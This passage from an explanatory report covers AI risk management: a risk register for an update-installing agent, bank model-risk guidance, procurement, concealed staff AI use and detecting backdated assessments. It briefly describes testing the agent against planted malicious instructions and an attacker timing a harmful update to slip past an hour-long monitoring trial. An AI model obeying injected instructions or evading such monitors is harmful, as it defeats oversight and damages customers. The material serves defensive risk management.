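| Customer data leak | 5% | $12 million | $0.6 million | $20 million | $1 million |
| Agent installs a bad update | 1% | $20 million | $0.2 million | $500 million | $5 million |

The agent ranks last by the company's own losses but first by total harm. This difference affects how much the company will spend on safeguards. A safeguard that costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of a bad update would save the company $100,000 a year, so the company would probably see it as a waste of money, even though it would save society $2.5 million.

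Insurance would make the ordinary ranking even more misleading. If the company insured its $20 million, the risk would almost disappear from its books, but the other $480 million would still fall on its customers and the people who rely on those customers. Ziosi and colleagues exclude this kind of risk transfer from their account of mitigation because it does not reduce harm.

The company's engineers disagree about the 1%, with estimates from 0.3% to 3%, so the expected harm is between $1.5 million and $15 million a year. Even at the bottom of that range, the agent ties for first place, so the company can give it priority without settling the disagreement.

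The company needs a limit as well as a ranking to decide whether to go ahead. The board decides that the chance of causing $500 million in harm to others must stay below 0.1% a year. Every estimate is above that, so the company cannot release the agent as planned.

The project team proposes to install each update on 1% of computers first and wait an hour for signs of trouble. An update that fails during this trial would do about $5 million of damage instead of $500 million. On the most pessimistic estimate, the trial would have to catch 97% of bad updates to meet the limit, since 3% × 3% = 0.09%. To check this, testers plant 100 bad updates. A trial that missed 3% or more of bad updates would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 100.

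The corrected entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The agent installs a faulty or malicious update on most customers' computers |
| Opened | 12 January, with the project proposal; training starts on 2 March |
| Owner | The chief operating officer, who controls the agent's permissions |
| Harm to others | $500 million; yearly chance 0.3% to 3%, best estimate 1% |
| Loss to the company | $20 million |
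| Limit | Yearly chance below 0.1%, set by the board on 26 January |
| Sign of danger (KRI) | The agent obeys a planted malicious instruction in more than 1 in 1,000 tests |
| Sign that the safeguard works (KCI) | The trial on 1% of computers catches all 100 planted updates |
| Test date | 1 May, on the version intended for release |
| First customers | 1 June at the earliest |
| Reviews | Every three months, and before any new model, tool or permission |
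| Stop condition | If the agent fails either test, or a bad update gets past the trial, the agent may not install updates |
| Who can stop it | The head of risk or any engineer on duty |
| Who can restart it | The board's risk committee |

The planted updates are the weakest part of this entry because they may be easier to catch than real ones. An attacker who knows that the trial lasts an hour can write an update that does nothing harmful for two hours. The testers should include some updates like this, and the company may have to make the trial longer. It is much easier to find this out in January than after customers have started to rely on quick updates.

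### Where the standard methods do not fit

Cost-benefit analysis normally needs a fairly good estimate of each probability. Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to frontier AI, where many harms are uncertain or hard to put a price on. One alternative is Robust Decision Making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. They test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does acceptably well in most of them.

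In the example, suppose the trial costs $1 million a year and catches 97% of bad updates:

| Yearly chance of a bad update | Expected harm without the trial | Expected harm with the trial, plus its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $1.5 million | $1.1 million |
| 1% | $5 million | $1.2 million |
| 3% | $15 million | $1.6 million |

The trial is better in every case, so the company does not need to know which probability is right. Real choices are rarely this clear, and the company would learn less from the method if the trial were better in one future and worse in another.

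Adding risks together is harder. If a company has ten unrelated projects, each with a 0.09% chance of causing $500 million in harm, every project meets a limit of 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of them causes the harm is about 0.9%. A company that sets a limit for the whole company therefore has to divide it among its projects and track the total. If all ten use the same model, a single flaw could affect them all at once.

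A company may also have to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, such as a risk of cyberattack against a risk of discrimination. Some industries accept a new risk if they have reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. Ziosi and colleagues find little research on whether such methods work for AI, and leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable. The simplest rule for a company's own risk register is that it should. Otherwise managers could offset a serious danger to one group with several small benefits to another.

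A board learns very little from a risk register entry such as "monitoring in place", because AI safeguards lack measured failure rates. The register should include how and when testers attacked the monitor and how many attacks got through.

European transport regulators use a rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing ones. If an AI developer instead accepts a slightly higher risk with each new model, it can miss the total increase, as it can with a series of small updates. The risk register should therefore keep the original estimate beside the latest one.

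### How banks manage the risks of models

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses. American regulators issued guidance on the risks of these models in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance is the most developed precedent for managing AI inside an ordinary company.

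Under this guidance, work on a model generally begins with a clear statement of its purpose. Banks commonly keep an inventory of their models, including those still under development, so risk staff can know about a model before anyone uses it. Developers test the model, and then someone validates it, generally before its first use.

Validation means checking the assumptions and data behind the model and comparing its results with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of borrowers would fail to repay and 5% did, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete, but it should warn the people who depend on the results and consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. Using a model for a new purpose calls for further analysis.

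The Federal Reserve also expects "effective challenge", which is criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. An AI company can hire experts fairly easily, but it also has to give them standing. The OpenAI employees who warned executives about security before the Hugging Face break-in apparently had too little standing.

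How much of this work a model needs depends on its purpose and on how much of the bank's business it affects. For a model that matters little, the bank may only have to list it and watch for changes that would make it matter more. An AI company could treat small experiments the same way. Internal auditors check that the whole process works but generally do not repeat the validation.

The new guidance has some large gaps as a template for AI because it excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. It covers other kinds of AI, so a bank would apply it to a machine-learning model that scores loans but not to a chatbot that discusses them with customers. KPMG (2026) notes that the agencies expect to request information about AI models, including the excluded kinds.

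The new guidance is also looser than the 2011 version it replaced, which called for a review of each model at least once a year. The timing can now vary. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

AI companies should not copy banks' definition of model risk, because it refers to "adverse financial consequences". A model that wrongly refused loans to everyone in one district might cost the bank very little. A bank's model also differs from a general-purpose model because it has one main purpose and the bank can eventually check its results.

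### Companies that buy AI

A hospital that buys an AI tool to write up doctors' notes had no say in how the supplier trained the model, but it can still start managing the risks early in its own purchasing process. Before it asks for bids, it can decide which mistakes it will not accept, such as a wrong dose, and who will check the notes. If it waits until it has chosen a product, it is likely to accept whatever mistakes that product makes.

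The hospital should then ask the supplier for evidence about the exact version on sale. A report on the underlying model may reveal little about the tool, because the supplier has added its own prompts, data and software. Useful evidence shows who ran the tests, which patients or recordings the tests included, what went wrong and what the supplier changed as a result.

Suppliers often keep their code and data secret. Banks have the same problem, and the Federal Reserve still expects them to validate the models they buy, either themselves or through outside experts. The hospital could run the tool on 200 past consultations for which it already has good notes. Even if the tool makes no serious mistakes in this test, its true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as about 1.5%, so doctors should go on checking its notes.

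An approved system may also change after the hospital buys it. COSO warns that a supplier's update can alter the risk, sometimes without visible notice, and suggests that companies may need to require suppliers to tell them about changes. The hospital could ask for 30 days' notice and the right to keep the old version during that time. It could then run the same 200 consultations through the new version.

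When a company updates an AI tool, it should compare the individual mistakes each version makes as well as the total. Both versions might make four mistakes, even though the old version's were scattered and the new version's all concern patients with the same accent.

Some AI never goes through procurement. A supplier may add an AI assistant to a calendar or accounting program that the company bought years ago. The company should therefore require an entry in its register before anybody switches on such a feature, even if it is free.

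A large supplier may refuse to give notice of updates or share its test results, especially if the customer is small. The customer can limit the damage by giving the tool less data and fewer permissions, or buy a different one. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that there is no standard way to list everything an AI product depends on. A company may use three products from different suppliers without knowing that they all rely on the same model.

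Staff also use AI that their employer has not approved. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach, and one in five reported a breach involving unapproved AI. Among those with AI governance policies, only 34% regularly checked for unapproved AI. Organisations that have suffered a breach are not typical, so the figures probably overstate the problem for companies in general.

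### Reviews that staff avoid

If a company's review takes two months and a chatbot takes two minutes to open, some employees will use the chatbot without declaring it. The company will then have assessed every declared tool but won't know about the rest. This is a good objection to heavy reviews at the intake stage.

Employees do hide their use of AI. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that more than half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to concealing it. That doesn't show that reviews were the reason, since some may have wanted credit for the work or worried about losing their jobs.

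A thorough review can miss many dangerous ideas if staff avoid it. Suppose, for example, that staff have 100 ideas for using AI, five of them dangerous, and that a full review recognises 95% of the dangerous ideas submitted to it. If staff conceal 40% of their ideas to avoid the review, including 40% of the dangerous ones, it will catch about 2.9 of the five (5 × 0.6 × 0.95).

The company could instead ask staff to fill in a ten-minute form for each idea and send only the worrying cases to full review. Suppose staff conceal 5% of their ideas, the form flags 80% of the dangerous ones they declare, and full review catches 95% of those. Of five dangerous ideas, the company then catches 5 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 3.6. Full review of every declared idea would catch more only if staff concealed less than 24% of their ideas.

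These figures are based on the assumption that people conceal safe and dangerous ideas equally often. If they mostly hide the dangerous ones, neither system will work well unless the company also checks some network records and expenses. Still, a short form for every use and a full review for a few seems the best arrangement for most companies. COSO similarly recommends rules that depend on a person's role and the risk, with advance clearance for high-risk uses. Offering staff an approved chatbot and promising an answer within a few days also help.

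The objection is weak against reviews of large training runs, because nobody could use 50,000 chips for two months unnoticed. It applies more to internal use at an AI company, where an engineer with access to a new model may be tempted to try it on real work before the review is finished.

### How many companies assess AI before using it

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, 37% of respondents said that their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. In the 2026 edition, which surveyed about 800 people in 92 countries, the figure was 64%.

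This is a large increase, although the people surveyed were not the same in both years, and they were describing their own organisations. The question also covered only security, so a company that checks whether a chatbot leaks passwords, but not whether it gives dangerous medical advice, could truthfully answer yes. A company could also answer yes whether it began checking at the first proposal or on the day before deployment.

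Independent ratings of AI developers are less encouraging. In July 2025 SaferAI, where most of Campos's co-authors work, rated the maturity of developers' risk management. Anthropic scored highest with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. SaferAI judged none of them better than weak. These scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI's own view of how developers should manage risk.

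The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, examined seven developers for its *AI Safety Index* that summer. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies received an overall grade above C+, the highest awarded.

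Such ratings depend largely on what companies disclose, so they can underrate a developer that does good work in private and overrate one that writes well about its plans. They also predate the state laws and the changes that OpenAI made in 2026. None of these surveys and ratings measures how many companies assess an AI system while they can still change its design.

### Telling an early start from a backdated file

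A company that started late may be tempted to write the missing assessment afterwards and backdate it. An auditor who sees only the finished document will find this hard to detect, because anyone can change a computer's clock or type an earlier date on a cover page.

A risk register's whole history is much harder to forge than a single version. Ziosi and colleagues recommend recording the register's scope, assumptions, methods and changes between versions. COSO calls for records of what a company evaluated, who approved it and when it changed. An auditor can ask for every version and compare them with records that the project team does not control, such as emails, board minutes, invoices and backups held by another department.

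An auditor can also tell from a file's contents that it was written late. In the software company's example, an assessment dated 12 January should not mention a weakness that testers discovered in April, or use a product name that the marketing department chose in March. A genuine early assessment usually contains some wrong guesses and unanswered questions, so the auditor should ask to see the drafts if every forecast proved correct.

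The most useful evidence is a decision that the assessment changed. If the January entry led the company to build a trial on 1% of computers, there should be a budget request, a design document and early code from the following weeks. The auditor can also ask the engineers separately when they first heard of the trial. An assessment that affected nobody's work may still be genuine, but it did little to manage the risk.

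A developer can make its dates easier to prove by giving an outsider a cryptographic hash of each version. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file changes the hash. The outsider can record the date without seeing the contents. The auditor later recalculates the hash and checks that it matches. A match proves that the file existed by that date, though not that anyone read it. A dishonest company could also register several contradictory assessments and later show only the best one, so the auditor should ask the outsider for a complete list.

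A small team may have discussed a risk properly but written little down, so a missing file does not prove that nobody considered it. The auditor may find evidence of the discussion in the team's messages and designs. A company that did start late should put the actual date on its assessment, list the decisions it has already made, and say which it can still reverse.
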